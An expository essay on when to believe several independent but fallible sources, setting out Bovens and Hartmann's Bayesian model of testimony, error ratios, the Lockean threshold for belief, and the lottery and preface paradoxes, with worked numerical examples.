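# When to believe testimony from several independent but unreliable sources

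## The question and the tools needed to answer it

People get most of their beliefs from other people, books and instruments, and few of these sources are always right. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, therefore need to explain when a fallible source's report is good enough to believe, and what changes when several such sources report on connected matters. Between 2000 and 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used probability to develop an answer.

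### The Greenland lecture

*How to Expand your Beliefs in an Uncertain World* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2002) starts with the example of a lecture on Greenland's wildlife. The listener has no beliefs about which animals live there, but she knows something about Greenland's climate and the climates that various animals like. An expert was due to speak, but the biology department has sent a newcomer in his place. If the newcomer reports large colonies of elk in a valley on the southern tip, the listener believes him. She would believe a report of wild boar only if it came from the expert, and she wouldn't believe a report of armadillos from either of them.

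None of these claims contradicts anything she already believes. Armadillos in Greenland are possible, since the valley might have a freak warm pocket and some Texan sailors might have let a pair loose as a joke. A test for consistency would therefore accept the claims about all three animals, so it can't explain why she accepts one and refuses another. The plausibility of the claim and the credentials of the speaker together explain the difference. The two trade off, so she can accept a less plausible claim from a speaker with better credentials. Hartmann and Bovens want to know whether anyone can state that trade-off precisely.

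The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines expansion as adding a sentence to a stock of beliefs, along with whatever then follows logically, and removing nothing. Revision also adds a sentence, but removes whatever has to go for the beliefs to stay consistent. Coming to believe in the elk is an expansion. If the lecturer had said that southern Greenland is as hot as Texas, the listener could have agreed only by giving up what she believed about the climate, which would have been a revision. Hartmann and Bovens consider only expansion, though they expect their approach to carry over to revision. Even for expansion, their approach conflicts with the standard logic of belief revision, which has a "success postulate" under which new information is always accepted.

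### Confidence as probability

The tools come from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a degree of belief of 0.8 that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the rules that these degrees should obey: they are never negative, they sum to 1 across a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities, and the degree for any proposition is the sum of the degrees for the possibilities in which it is true. For example, a listener who assigns 0.3 to there being boar in the valley must assign 0.7 to there being none.

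The listener was in the room, so she is certain that the lecturer said "there are boar in the valley", but she is unsure whether there are any boar in that valley in Greenland. The problem is how much her certainty about the report should change her confidence in its content.

We can add numbers to the parable. Suppose that before the lecture she gives boar a probability of 0.3, and that the newcomer would report boar with probability 0.8 if they were there and 0.2 if they were not. In a thousand such lectures, the valley would have boar in 300, and the newcomer would report them in 240 of those. It would have none in the other 700, and he would still report them in 140. He would therefore report boar 380 times and be right in 240 of those, or 63%. This is the conditional probability of boar given the report, written P(boar | report). It equals the probability that there are boar and he reports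 them, divided by the probability that he reports them.

On hearing the report, the listener should move from 0.3 to 0.63. Bayesians call this step conditionalization. She strikes out the possibilities that the evidence rules out, here the 620 lectures with no report of boar, and scales up the rest until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' theorem gives the same result without the imaginary lectures. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

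P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

which for the boar comes to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63 once more. The starting value P(H) is the prior probability and the result is the posterior.

The theorem does not fix the prior. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading confidence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. Hartmann and Bovens start from the priors a person has. Two listeners who know different things about boar can therefore reasonably leave the same lecture with different beliefs.

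### How reliable a source is

Two numbers describe the newcomer: p, the chance that he reports something if it is true, and q, the chance that he reports it if it is false. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, compare them to the true positive and false positive rates of a medical test, and assume that the person who hears the reports knows both. Once a report has come in, only their ratio matters. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' theorem by p gives, for the boar,

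P(boar | report) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x), where x = q/p.

We call x the error ratio. The newcomer's is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. An expert with an error ratio of 1/20 is twenty times as likely to report boar when they are there as when they are not. He might be talkative (p = 0.8, q = 0.04) or taciturn (p = 0.4, q = 0.02). The taciturn expert is less useful because he more often fails to report boar that are there, but when he does report them, he deserves the same confidence as the talkative one.

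With made-up priors for the other two animals, the parable comes out like this:

| Report | Prior | After the newcomer's report (x = 1/4) | After the expert's report (x = 1/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elk | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Wild boar | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Armadillos | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

If believing something means being at least, say, 80% confident of it, these figures match all the listener's verdicts. The expert's testimony makes armadillos almost twenty times as probable as before, but still very improbable.

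The scale runs from truth-tellers (x = 0), who never report a falsehood, to randomizers (x = 1), who are as likely to report something when it is false as when it is true. Neither kind of source poses much of a problem. A listener who knows that the lecturer is a truth-teller can be certain of what he reports, and one who knows that he is a randomizer can ignore him, because Bayes' theorem with x = 1 gives back the prior. Bovens and Hartmann therefore require p > q > 0, which puts their sources strictly between the two extremes. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, calls such sources partially reliable and says that a report from one should raise the probability of its content, but not to 1.

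Bovens and Hartmann deal with liars, an apparent exception, in a footnote. A source known to say the opposite of the truth every time is very informative, because the hearer can reverse its reports. A source is useless only if its reports have no connection with the facts.

### What makes sources independent

With more than one source, the hearer also has to ask where the reports came from. Bovens and Hartmann use a murder case. One witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but the witnesses may have agreed on the story beforehand, or all three may have seen only the jacket and two of them guessed at the knife and the affair. In either case, the fit between the reports is very weak evidence that the story is true.

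Independent sources, then, are sources that each observe the fact they report on and respond to nothing else: not to what other sources say, and not to the facts that other sources are reporting. They may still get their own fact wrong. In probabilistic terms, once it is settled whether the reported proposition is true, further information about other facts or other reports makes no difference to the chance of the report:

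P(report of R | R, other facts and reports) = P(report of R | R)

and likewise with not-R in place of R. This is conditional independence. Philosophers also say that the fact "screens off" the report from everything else.

In Olsson's example, Helen says that Robert owns a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The contents of these reports are connected, because criminals are more likely than most people to own guns. The reports can still be independent, but this requires that once we know whether Robert is a criminal, neither his owning a gun nor Helen's saying so changes the probability that Peter will call him a criminal.

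Even when two reports are independent, one can make the other more likely. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, points out that reports which track the same fact will tend to go together. Suppose two newcomers, each with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, speak separately about the boar. Before either speaks, the chance that the second will report boar is 0.38. After the first has reported them, it is 0.58, because boar are now more likely. But whatever the first newcomer said, the chance is 0.8 if there are boar and 0.2 if there are none.

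Hudson thinks this requirement is too easy to meet. He argues that a scientist could rerun an experiment with some trivial change, count the rerun as conditionally independent, and with little effort push the support for a claim towards its limit. This argument seems to overlook that the condition must also hold when the claim is false. A rerun on a faulty instrument fails it, because one false positive then makes another more likely. Hudson himself traces the problem to shared causes unrelated to the truth of the claim. His complaint works better as a warning that real independence is rare than as an objection to the definition.

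When the condition holds, several unreliable reports can together be strong evidence. The odds that there are armadillos in the valley start at 1 to 999. Each independent report from a newcomer multiplies those odds by four, which is 1 divided by his error ratio. After five such reports the listener should be about 51% confident that the armadillos are there, and after six about 80%. Six newcomers can therefore make the claim probable when one expert cannot, provided that they didn't all rely on the same source.

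### From Lewis's witnesses to Bovens and Hartmann

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation*. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, he imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may do little for the story, and the story may be improbable to begin with, but the agreement makes it highly probable, because a false witness has so many stories to choose from that several of them would hardly hit on the same one. Lewis insisted that each report must carry some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs owe their justification to how well they hang together, and he argued that enough agreement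 among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report counted for anything. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that this cannot happen if independence means conditional independence. The reason is easy to see from the error ratio: a report that counts for nothing has x = 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them where they were, however often one does it. (Lewis's own notion of independence was weaker, and BonJour's claim is consistent with it, so the proof depends on a choice of definition.)

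In 2000 Bovens and Erik Olsson analyzed the dispute using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on others. Their *Coherentism, Reliability and Bayesian Networks* distinguished several meanings of a "dubious" source. The hearer may know that the source is no better than a coin flip, know that it is better than a coin flip but imperfect, or not know which sort of source it is. Whether coherence raises confidence depends on which meaning is used. Bovens and Hartmann used the second meaning in their model, which they developed in a series of papers from 2000 to 2003 and in a book, *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

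### Surprise, reliability and coherence

In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann (2000) name three factors that determine how confident someone should be in a whole set of reports. One is coherence, which they illustrate with a search for the gene behind a disease. Scientists run several independent and imperfect tests. Each test points to a region of the human genome, and the regions overlap. How sure should the scientists be that the gene lies in the overlap? Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 paper extends this example to all three factors.

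How confident researchers should be that they have located a gene depends partly on surprise. They should be less sure if their test results overlap in a place where nobody expected to find the gene. Confidence also depends on reliability, since good tests warrant more of it than poor ones that give the same results. The third factor, coherence, is harder to isolate. Suppose that one laboratory's tests all point to nearly the same narrow stretch, while another's point to broad stretches that extend in different directions and overlap only in that same narrow stretch. The overlap is identical, so it is equally surprising in both laboratories, and the tests are equally reliable. The first laboratory nevertheless has better reason to think that it has found the gene.

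In the Greenland lecture, surprise and coherence were hard to tell apart because both were part of how plausible the claim was, given what the listener already believed. Bovens and Hartmann bring the two cases under one model by treating a person's existing beliefs as the contents of earlier reports from fallible sources. A new report then has to fit with the earlier ones, and the listener's confidence has to cover the whole collection. Surprise and reliability are easy to express as numbers, but Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no single measure of coherence exists.

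## When high confidence counts as belief

The newcomer's report leaves the Greenland listener 63% confident that there are boar in the valley. Whether she now believes it depends on where belief begins, and the figures in the parable matched her verdicts only because of an assumed cut-off at 80%. In 1992 the philosopher Richard Foley named the general idea the Lockean thesis, after some remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. According to this thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition A exactly when it is rational to be confident in A to at least some threshold degree t:

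believe A if and only if P(A) ≥ t

(Some writers require confidence strictly above t, which makes a difference only to someone sitting exactly on the line.)

The thesis connects degrees of confidence with belief. Bayes' theorem gives a number, but someone who asks whether to believe a witness usually wants a yes or a no. Bovens and Hartmann need the thesis because their model alone determines only how confident a hearer should be in a set of reports, not whether to believe them. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst separates two versions of the thesis. In the first, believing something is just being confident enough of it. In the second, belief and confidence are distinct states, but a rational person believes exactly what they are confident enough of. The question about testimony requires only the second version.

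### What fixes the threshold

The only obvious threshold for belief is a confidence of 1. As Rosanna Keefe points out, anyone who chooses another threshold seems to need to explain why it is 0.75, say, and not 0.749. But if the threshold were 1, we could never believe fallible sources, since their reports never make a doubtful hearer certain. Keefe prefers to treat belief as vague, with borderline cases and no sharp threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) puts the threshold above 1/2, because a rational person shouldn't find a statement and its negation equally fit to believe.

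That leaves a wide range. One way to narrow it is to ask what a person stands to gain and lose by believing. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains R for each true belief, loses W for each false one, and gets nothing for propositions on which she has no belief. If her confidence in A is P(A), then believing A has an expected value of

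R × P(A) − W × (1 − P(A))

This is at least zero when P(A) ≥ W/(R + W), so W/(R + W) is her threshold. If a false belief is twice as bad for her as a true one is good, the threshold is 2/3. The Greenland listener's 80% corresponds to a false belief being four times as bad as a true one is good.

Easwaran also explains why W should be no smaller than R. If a false belief were less bad than a true belief is good, she would do better to believe both that there are boar and that there are none than to believe neither, since one of the two beliefs must be true and would outweigh the false one.

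The derivation explains why there should be a threshold, but the threshold's height depends on R and W, which the derivation doesn't supply. William James, who originated this picture, thought that the balance between seeking truth and avoiding error was a matter of temperament. If he is right, two listeners with the same evidence and the same confidence may differ over whether to believe the lecturer without either having made a mistake.

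Dorst lets the two values change with the context and with the proposition. A physicist studying black holes has much to gain from a true belief about whether they destroy information and little from one about whether her garbage disposal destroys spoons. For a detective looking for a missing murder weapon, it is the other way round. Dorst thinks ordinary speech supports this view, because no fixed threshold fits what people say. Most people would say they think a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875. But if a study put the probability that a new fundamental particle exists at 0.9, many would say they didn't yet think it exists.

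Whether high confidence counts as belief also depends on the practical stakes. If an expert reports that there are no boar in the valley, the listener might become 95% confident that there are none. That is enough for compiling a list of local animals. But if she is deciding whether her children's tent needs a fence, a 5% chance of boar may be enough to make her build one. A Lockean can say that the threshold rises above 95% in the second case because a false belief would do more harm. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, prefers to do without a threshold. On his account, someone believes a proposition only if taking it as given would not change her answer to any question she is interested in. The listener who builds the fence fails this test, because she would not build it if she took it as given that there were no boar. Weatherson argues that even complete confidence need not amount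 to belief, so on his account no value of t would be right.

### Likely, but not believed?

Some philosophers think that these thresholds are already too high. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that to believe something in the everyday sense is merely to think it likely, while asserting it takes something closer to complete confidence. "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while "It will rain, but I'm not sure it will" sounds almost contradictory. On this view, the listener already believes the newcomer about the boar when she is 63% confident, but she shouldn't flatly tell her family that there are boar in Greenland.

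Dorst accepts the weak view and takes it further. Suppose that Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who will win, most people would say they think Steve will, although he is more likely to lose. If one person held the other 520 tickets, most would name that person instead. Dorst attributes this to the pressure to answer the question "who will win?", which lowers the penalty for a wrong answer. If a true belief gains 1 and the penalty for a false one falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold for belief falls from 2/3 to just under 0.48, so Steve's 0.48 chance is high enough for people to believe he will win. A threshold below 1/2 would normally let someone believe both a proposition and its negation. Dorst prevents this by requiring that the threshold for "Steve will lose" rise whenever the threshold for "Steve will win" falls.

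The evidence for weak belief comes largely from how people use "think" and "believe", and critics dispute it with evidence of the same kind. "I don't think it will rain" normally means that the speaker thinks it won't, but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it won't. Defenders of the weak view take this as a sign that "think" is a weak word and "certain" a strong one. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that other everyday expressions for belief fail such tests. "I'm not convinced it will rain", for instance, leaves the speaker free to have no view. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* separately questions whether defenders of the view can treat beliefs in "if" sentences by the method they use elsewhere. The dispute may be partly about a word, since nobody denies that people sometimes think something likely and sometimes are sure of it. Anyone who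 applies the Lockean thesis to testimony still has to settle which of these states the hearer is aiming for.

A different objection is that no level of confidence is enough for belief when the evidence is purely statistical. A ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 others is almost certain to lose, but many philosophers say that its owner should believe only that it will probably lose. Lara Buchak (2014) describes someone whose phone disappears from a room where the only people were Jake and Barbara. If all else the owner knows is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, she should be 91% confident that Jake took it, yet it seems wrong for her to believe on that basis that he did. If she has no such statistic, but a witness with an error ratio of 1/10 says that it was Jake, Bayes' theorem again gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. Belief seems much more reasonable in this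 case. If it is, then whether she should believe that Jake took the phone depends on more than how confident she should be.

Dorst answers that people form beliefs from bare statistics all the time. When they hear that there is a 70% chance of rain, they say they think it will rain. They think a friend will like starfruit because most people do. He grants that statistics can't produce a more demanding attitude, but he identifies that attitude with being certain and denies that it is belief. This reply is fair for starfruit but less convincing for Jake, whom the owner would be accusing of theft. Raising the threshold because a false accusation does serious harm doesn't help, since a higher threshold would exclude the witness along with the statistic. A Lockean has to insist that the two cases are equal when the numbers are equal, and explain the contrary feeling by saying that real witnesses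 usually offer more than a number, since one can question them and they may have seen other things.

The objection is weaker against a theory of testimony than against the Lockean thesis in general, because testimony provides a report that depends on the fact reported, and the statistic about men and phones does not. The objection still applies to the prior. If the listener's knowledge of the climate made her 95% confident that there were elk, then with a threshold of 80% she would have believed it before the lecture began.

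### The lottery and the preface

Even those who are happy to believe that a single ticket will lose face a problem when they consider all the tickets. The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented it in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, and a threshold of 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so a Lockean believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she should also believe the conjunction of her beliefs, she should believe that every ticket will lose, even though she is certain that one will win.

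The conjunction principle fails at the eleventh ticket. The probability that the first ten tickets all lose is 0.99, which just reaches the threshold, but the probability that the first eleven all lose is 0.989. She therefore believes that the first ten will all lose, and believes that the eleventh will lose, but doesn't believe that the first eleven will all lose. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because for any t below 1, the same failure occurs in a large enough lottery.

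David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that such books always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Suppose the book has 300 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and mistakes in different claims are independent. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.951. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false, without needing to be certain that anything is false. Someone who hears many reports is in the same position, with many well-supported propositions and good reason to think that some source is wrong.

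The paradoxes depend on three assumptions: the Lockean thesis with a threshold below 1, the principle that one should believe the conjunction of what one believes, and the requirement that a rational person not believe a contradiction. Few philosophers want to give up the third, so most of the debate is over the first two. Foley kept the Lockean thesis and dropped the conjunction principle, because each belief has a small risk of error and a conjunction combines those risks.

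Easwaran's scoring method supports Foley. In a three-ticket lottery, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose will have two true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 2R − W. If W is less than 2R, she scores higher than someone who suspends judgment on all three, whichever ticket wins, even though she knows her beliefs can't all be true. Anyone who says she should give them all up has to appeal to something other than the value of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

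The obvious objection is that people reason by combining their beliefs. A detective who believes that the murderer was left-handed, and that only one left-handed person had a key, expects to be entitled to the conclusion. If conjunction fails, she may be entitled to believe each premise but not what follows from them together. Makinson, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, offers a compromise by treating conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which people may use even though it can lower the probability of what they conclude. If two propositions each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.98, and for three the minimum is 0.97. The detective therefore loses little by combining two such premises, but combining a hundred could reduce the probability to zero.

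Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, try to keep conjunction by requiring higher confidence in each belief. To guarantee a confidence of 0.9 in all 300 claims together, the author would need a confidence of about 0.9997 in each. They call the resulting attitude "quasi-dogmatism", since a person could believe only what is nearly certain. This standard would rule out almost all ordinary testimony.

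James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens replied to the paradoxes in *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief* (1999), a year before Bovens and Hartmann published their model. They kept the Lockean thesis and used the paradoxes to work out how belief and confidence are related. Someone's willingness to believe lottery propositions gives away her threshold. If she believes of each ticket in a 1,000-ticket lottery that it will lose, but won't believe it of a ticket in a 50-ticket lottery, then her threshold is above 0.98 and no higher than 0.999. The threshold in turn limits how her beliefs can conflict. When a group of beliefs can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1, and each of those chances is at most 1 − t. An inconsistent group must therefore have at least 1/(1 − t) members, and that is also the size of the smallest lottery that causes trouble:

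| Cost of a false belief, if a true one gains 1 | Threshold | Smallest lottery in which she believes that each ticket will lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 tickets |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 tickets |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 tickets |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 tickets |

On this approach, small groups of high-confidence beliefs are safe to combine, but large ones may not be. This is less tidy than ordinary logic, but it explains how the author of a preface can reasonably believe each claim in the book and also believe that the book contains an error.

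The conjunction principle also holds in some situations without any special demand on each belief, and *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* studies these situations. When a person distinguishes only finitely many ways that things might be, the test is to add up the probabilities of those that are individually more probable than 1 − t. If the total is at least t, she can believe the conjunction of everything she believes. With a threshold of 0.8, a listener who is considering only whether there are boar, and is 90% confident that there are, passes the test. In a five-ticket lottery, no outcome is more probable than 0.2, so the total is zero and she fails. Hannes Leitgeb builds a theory of belief on the related idea that a belief must have a high probability that would stay high under any new evidence consistent with it. *Probabilistically stable revision and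 comparative probability* (2025) develops this idea. Leitgeb's theory, like those of Isaac Levi and of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, replaces the simple threshold with a different rule.

### Each report, or all of them together

Because conjunction can fail, "believing what the sources reported" is ambiguous. Suppose that n sources have reported the propositions R1 to Rn. A hearer might apply the threshold item by item, and believe the reports if

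P(Ri | all the reports) ≥ t, for every i from 1 to n

Or she might apply it jointly, and believe them if

P(R1 and R2 and … and Rn | all the reports) ≥ t

Foley's thesis, applied to one proposition at a time, gives the item-by-item test. Bovens and Hartmann cite both Foley and the paper by Hawthorne and Bovens to support equating belief with high confidence. But they apply the threshold to the joint confidence, which is the probability that every proposition in the information set is true, given all the reports.

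The joint test avoids many of the problems that the paradoxes raise. Whatever follows from a set of propositions is at least as probable as their conjunction. So if the conjunction reaches the threshold, each proposition in the set does too, as does any conclusion that the hearer deduces from several of them together. The detective can therefore draw her inference again. A set that passes the test must also be consistent, because an inconsistent set has a joint probability of zero. The joint test also suits cases like Bovens and Hartmann's search for a gene, where the gene lies in the overlap only if all the tests are right.

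The problem gets worse as the number of reports grows. Suppose that a hearer with a threshold of 0.8 is 99% confident of each of several reports on unrelated subjects. Her joint confidence in 22 of them is just over 0.80, and in 23 it is 0.79. She can't believe all 23 together, although they are equally well supported, and the test gives her no way to choose which one to leave out. Over a lifetime people accept many thousands of reports, and if these all belonged to one information set, joint confidence in them would fall below any sensible threshold.

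The joint test therefore works only for limited sets, such as the evidence in one murder case or the results from one laboratory. Somebody has to decide where a set ends, and the decision can affect what the hearer believes. Limiting the test this way also brings back the preface paradox on a larger scale. A hearer may be 90% confident in the whole of each of 50 separate stories and still be nearly certain that at least one contains a mistake. She can combine her beliefs freely within a story, but not across all 50.

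For a small set of connected reports these drawbacks are modest, and the joint test takes into account how the reports' possible errors overlap, which the item-by-item test ignores. Suppose a hearer has a confidence of 0.9 in each of three reports. Her confidence that all three are true could be as high as 0.9, if they must be true or false together, or as low as 0.7, if no two can be false at once. With a threshold of 0.8, the reports pass the item-by-item test in either case, but they pass the joint test only if their possible errors overlap enough.

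## How surprise and reliability set confidence in several reports

To apply the joint test, a hearer needs to know the probability that everything her sources reported is true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this probability depends only on the sources' error ratio and how she spread her confidence over the possibilities before anyone spoke.

### Two witnesses, four possibilities

Suppose a detective hears two independent witnesses. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, and the other that the weapon was a kitchen knife. Hartmann and Bovens represent a case like this as two overlapping circles inside a square of area 1. The square contains every way things might have happened. One circle contains the possibilities in which the murderer wore the jacket, and the other contains those in which the weapon was the knife. In their example, the overlap has an area of 0.15, each circle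 has another 0.25 outside the overlap, and 0.35 of the square lies outside both circles.

To work out joint confidence, we can group the regions by how many of the two propositions are false. The probability is 0.15 that neither is false, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 that exactly one is, and 0.35 that both are. Bovens and Hartmann call these probabilities the weight vector, (a0, a1, a2). The prior joint probability is a0, which is low when the information is surprising.

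Now suppose each witness reports a fact with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.04 if it is false, so the error ratio x is 1/20. In 10,000 such murders, both propositions would be true in 1,500, and both witnesses would report them in 64% of those, or 960. Exactly one proposition would be true in 5,000. For both witnesses to make their reports in those cases, one would have to be mistaken, which would happen in 3.2% of them, or 160. Neither proposition would be true in 3,500, and both witnesses would mistakenly make their reports in only about 6 of those. The detective would therefore hear this story about 1,126 times, and all of it would be true in 960 of them, or 85%.

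Her confidence in each proposition separately should be higher, at 92%, because the jacket is real in half of the 160 cases with one mistake, and the knife is real in the other half. If her threshold for belief is 80%, she can believe the whole story, but if it is 90%, she can believe only each witness's report separately.

### Any number of reports

The same steps work for n propositions. Bayes' theorem says that joint confidence equals

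P(all the reports | all the propositions are true) × a0 / P(all the reports)

Because the sources are independent, the chance of getting all the reports is a product with one factor for each source. The factor is p if that source's proposition is true and q if it is false. If every proposition is true, the chance is pⁿ. If exactly one is false, it is pⁿ⁻¹q, whichever one it is, since the sources are equally reliable. In general, if i propositions are false, the chance is pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ. Adding up these chances, each weighted by its prior probability, gives

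P(all the reports) = a0pⁿ + a1pⁿ⁻¹q + a2pⁿ⁻²q² + … + anqⁿ

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pⁿ turns every q/p into x and leaves

P* = a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ)

where P* is joint confidence after the reports. For the detective this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.0025), or 0.85 again.

Each term in the denominator after the first is the prior probability of a rival explanation for the reports, multiplied by x once for every mistake that explanation requires. With x = 1/20, an explanation with one mistake counts for 1/20 of its prior probability, and one with two mistakes counts for 1/400. The detective therefore has little reason to worry that both witnesses are wrong, even though she initially thought this more likely than both being right.

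The formula also reduces what the hearer has to know. Ten propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, but the weight vector has only eleven entries. The hearer has to judge how likely each number of false propositions is, from zero to ten, but not which ones would be false.

### What surprise costs

Lowering a0 alone would lower joint confidence, but the weights must add up to 1, so at least one other weight must rise. The comparison is simplest when both witnesses report the same fact. Both reports are then true or both are false, so a1 is zero and the reports fit together perfectly. If two witnesses with x = 1/20 both report the jacket, the detective should be 99% confident of it if its prior probability was 0.15, 80% if it was 0.01, and 29% if it was 0.001.

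When the reports have different contents, surprise is harder to separate from a poor fit between them. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, rearrange the formula for two reports so that the separation is visible:

P* = a0 / (a0 + (1 − a0)x² + a1(x − x²))

The term (1 − a0)x² is the doubt that would remain if both witnesses had reported the same fact. The term a1(x − x²) is the extra doubt because one report might be true without the other. In the story of the jacket and the knife, the second term is eleven times as large as the first, so the detective's 15% doubt has little to do with how surprising the story was.

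We can check this by shrinking the overlap and the two outer parts of the circles to a tenth of their area, which changes the weights to 0.015, 0.05 and 0.935. The whole story becomes ten times as surprising, but the overlap still takes up the same share of the two circles. By that standard, one of several that philosophers have proposed, the reports fit together as well as before. Joint confidence falls only from 0.85 to 0.76.

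These comparisons hold the error ratio fixed, which isn't always realistic. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. It prints the right number 99% of the time, and when it makes a mistake, every wrong number is equally likely. Beforehand, a reader gives ticket 4,217 a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. If the paper then prints that number, she should be 99% confident that the ticket won. Although the report is very surprising, a mistaken newspaper would almost certainly have printed a different wrong number, so the error ratio for this report is about one in a million. C. I. Lewis relied on the same fact when he said that false witnesses have many stories to choose from. Surprise lowers confidence most when the surprising claim is one that unreliable sources tend to make. The armadillo claim is closer to this case, because a lecturer who is joking or confused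 might well pick on armadillos.

### What reliability buys

With the detective's weights fixed at 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35, joint confidence depends on the error ratio as follows:

| Error ratio (x) | Joint confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/20 | 0.85 |
| 1/10 | 0.74 |
| 1/4 | 0.51 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

She needs witnesses with an error ratio of 1/14 or lower to reach an 80% threshold. Two witnesses of the newcomer's quality would leave her confidence close to 50%.

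The first row covers truth-tellers and the last covers randomizers. Truth-tellers make the detective certain, however badly their reports fit together, as long as the propositions can all be true. If they can't, a0 is zero and joint confidence stays at zero. Randomizers leave joint confidence at a0, however well their reports fit together.

As with the talkative and taciturn experts on Greenland, only the ratio of p to q affects the result. Bovens and Hartmann therefore distinguish a source's general reliability from its reliability on the report it has made. A source that never reports a falsehood deserves complete confidence when it does report something, even if it misses most truths.

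The error ratio q/p is enough only once the source has spoken. If the witness says nothing, p and q matter separately. Silence from a talkative witness (p = 0.8, q = 0.04) should lower the probability of the jacket from 0.40 to 0.12, since he would probably have mentioned a jacket if there had been one. Silence from a taciturn witness with the same error ratio (p = 0.4, q = 0.02) should lower it only to 0.29.

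Bovens and Hartmann's papers differ over what it means for a source not to affirm a proposition. In their 2000 version of the model, the source denies the proposition, while in the later versions it merely fails to report it. A witness with p = 0.4 therefore denies 60% of the truths put to him in the 2000 version, but only fails to report them in the later ones. It is much odder to rely on a witness who denies most truths, but the formula is the same in all versions because it covers only cases in which every source has affirmed its proposition.

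If x is above 1, the source is more likely to report a proposition when it is false, so its report lowers confidence. Two witnesses with x = 2 would lower the detective's joint confidence from 0.15 to 0.06. For a consistent liar, p is 0 and q is 1, so q/p is undefined, but the formula written with p and q still applies and gives zero. A detective who knows that both witnesses always lie can conclude that there was neither a jacket nor a knife. An imperfect liar can be useful too, because he still has what *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) calls a "lawful relationship with the truth". If he reports a jacket with probability 0.1 when there was one and 0.9 when there wasn't, his report is evidence against the jacket with an error ratio of 1/9.

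Reversing a lie is most informative when there are only two possibilities. If a known liar names one of ten suspects, the detective can rule out only that person, leaving nine. She also has to know the witness's habit. The model in this form doesn't address the harder problem of not knowing whether a witness is honest, lying or guessing.

### When everyone reports the same thing

If n sources all report one proposition, the only weights above zero are a0 and an, and the formula reduces to

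P* = a0 / (a0 + (1 − a0)xⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann use this expression for a set of reports that fit together perfectly. It also shows how agreement accumulates. Take a proposition with a prior probability of 0.01 and sources with an error ratio of 0.2:

| Number of reports | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.97 |

The third and fifth reports carry equal weight as evidence because each multiplies the odds by five, but the third raises the probability by 36 percentage points and the fifth by only 11. Multiplying the odds by five changes the probability a great deal when it is near 50%, and hardly at all when the proposition is very improbable or nearly certain. A hearer who stops after two reports because she is still doubtful may be one or two reports away from belief.

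The number of reports that a threshold t requires follows from the odds. They start at a0/(1 − a0) and have to reach t/(1 − t), so n must be at least

log[ (t/(1 − t)) × ((1 − a0)/a0) ] / log(1/x)

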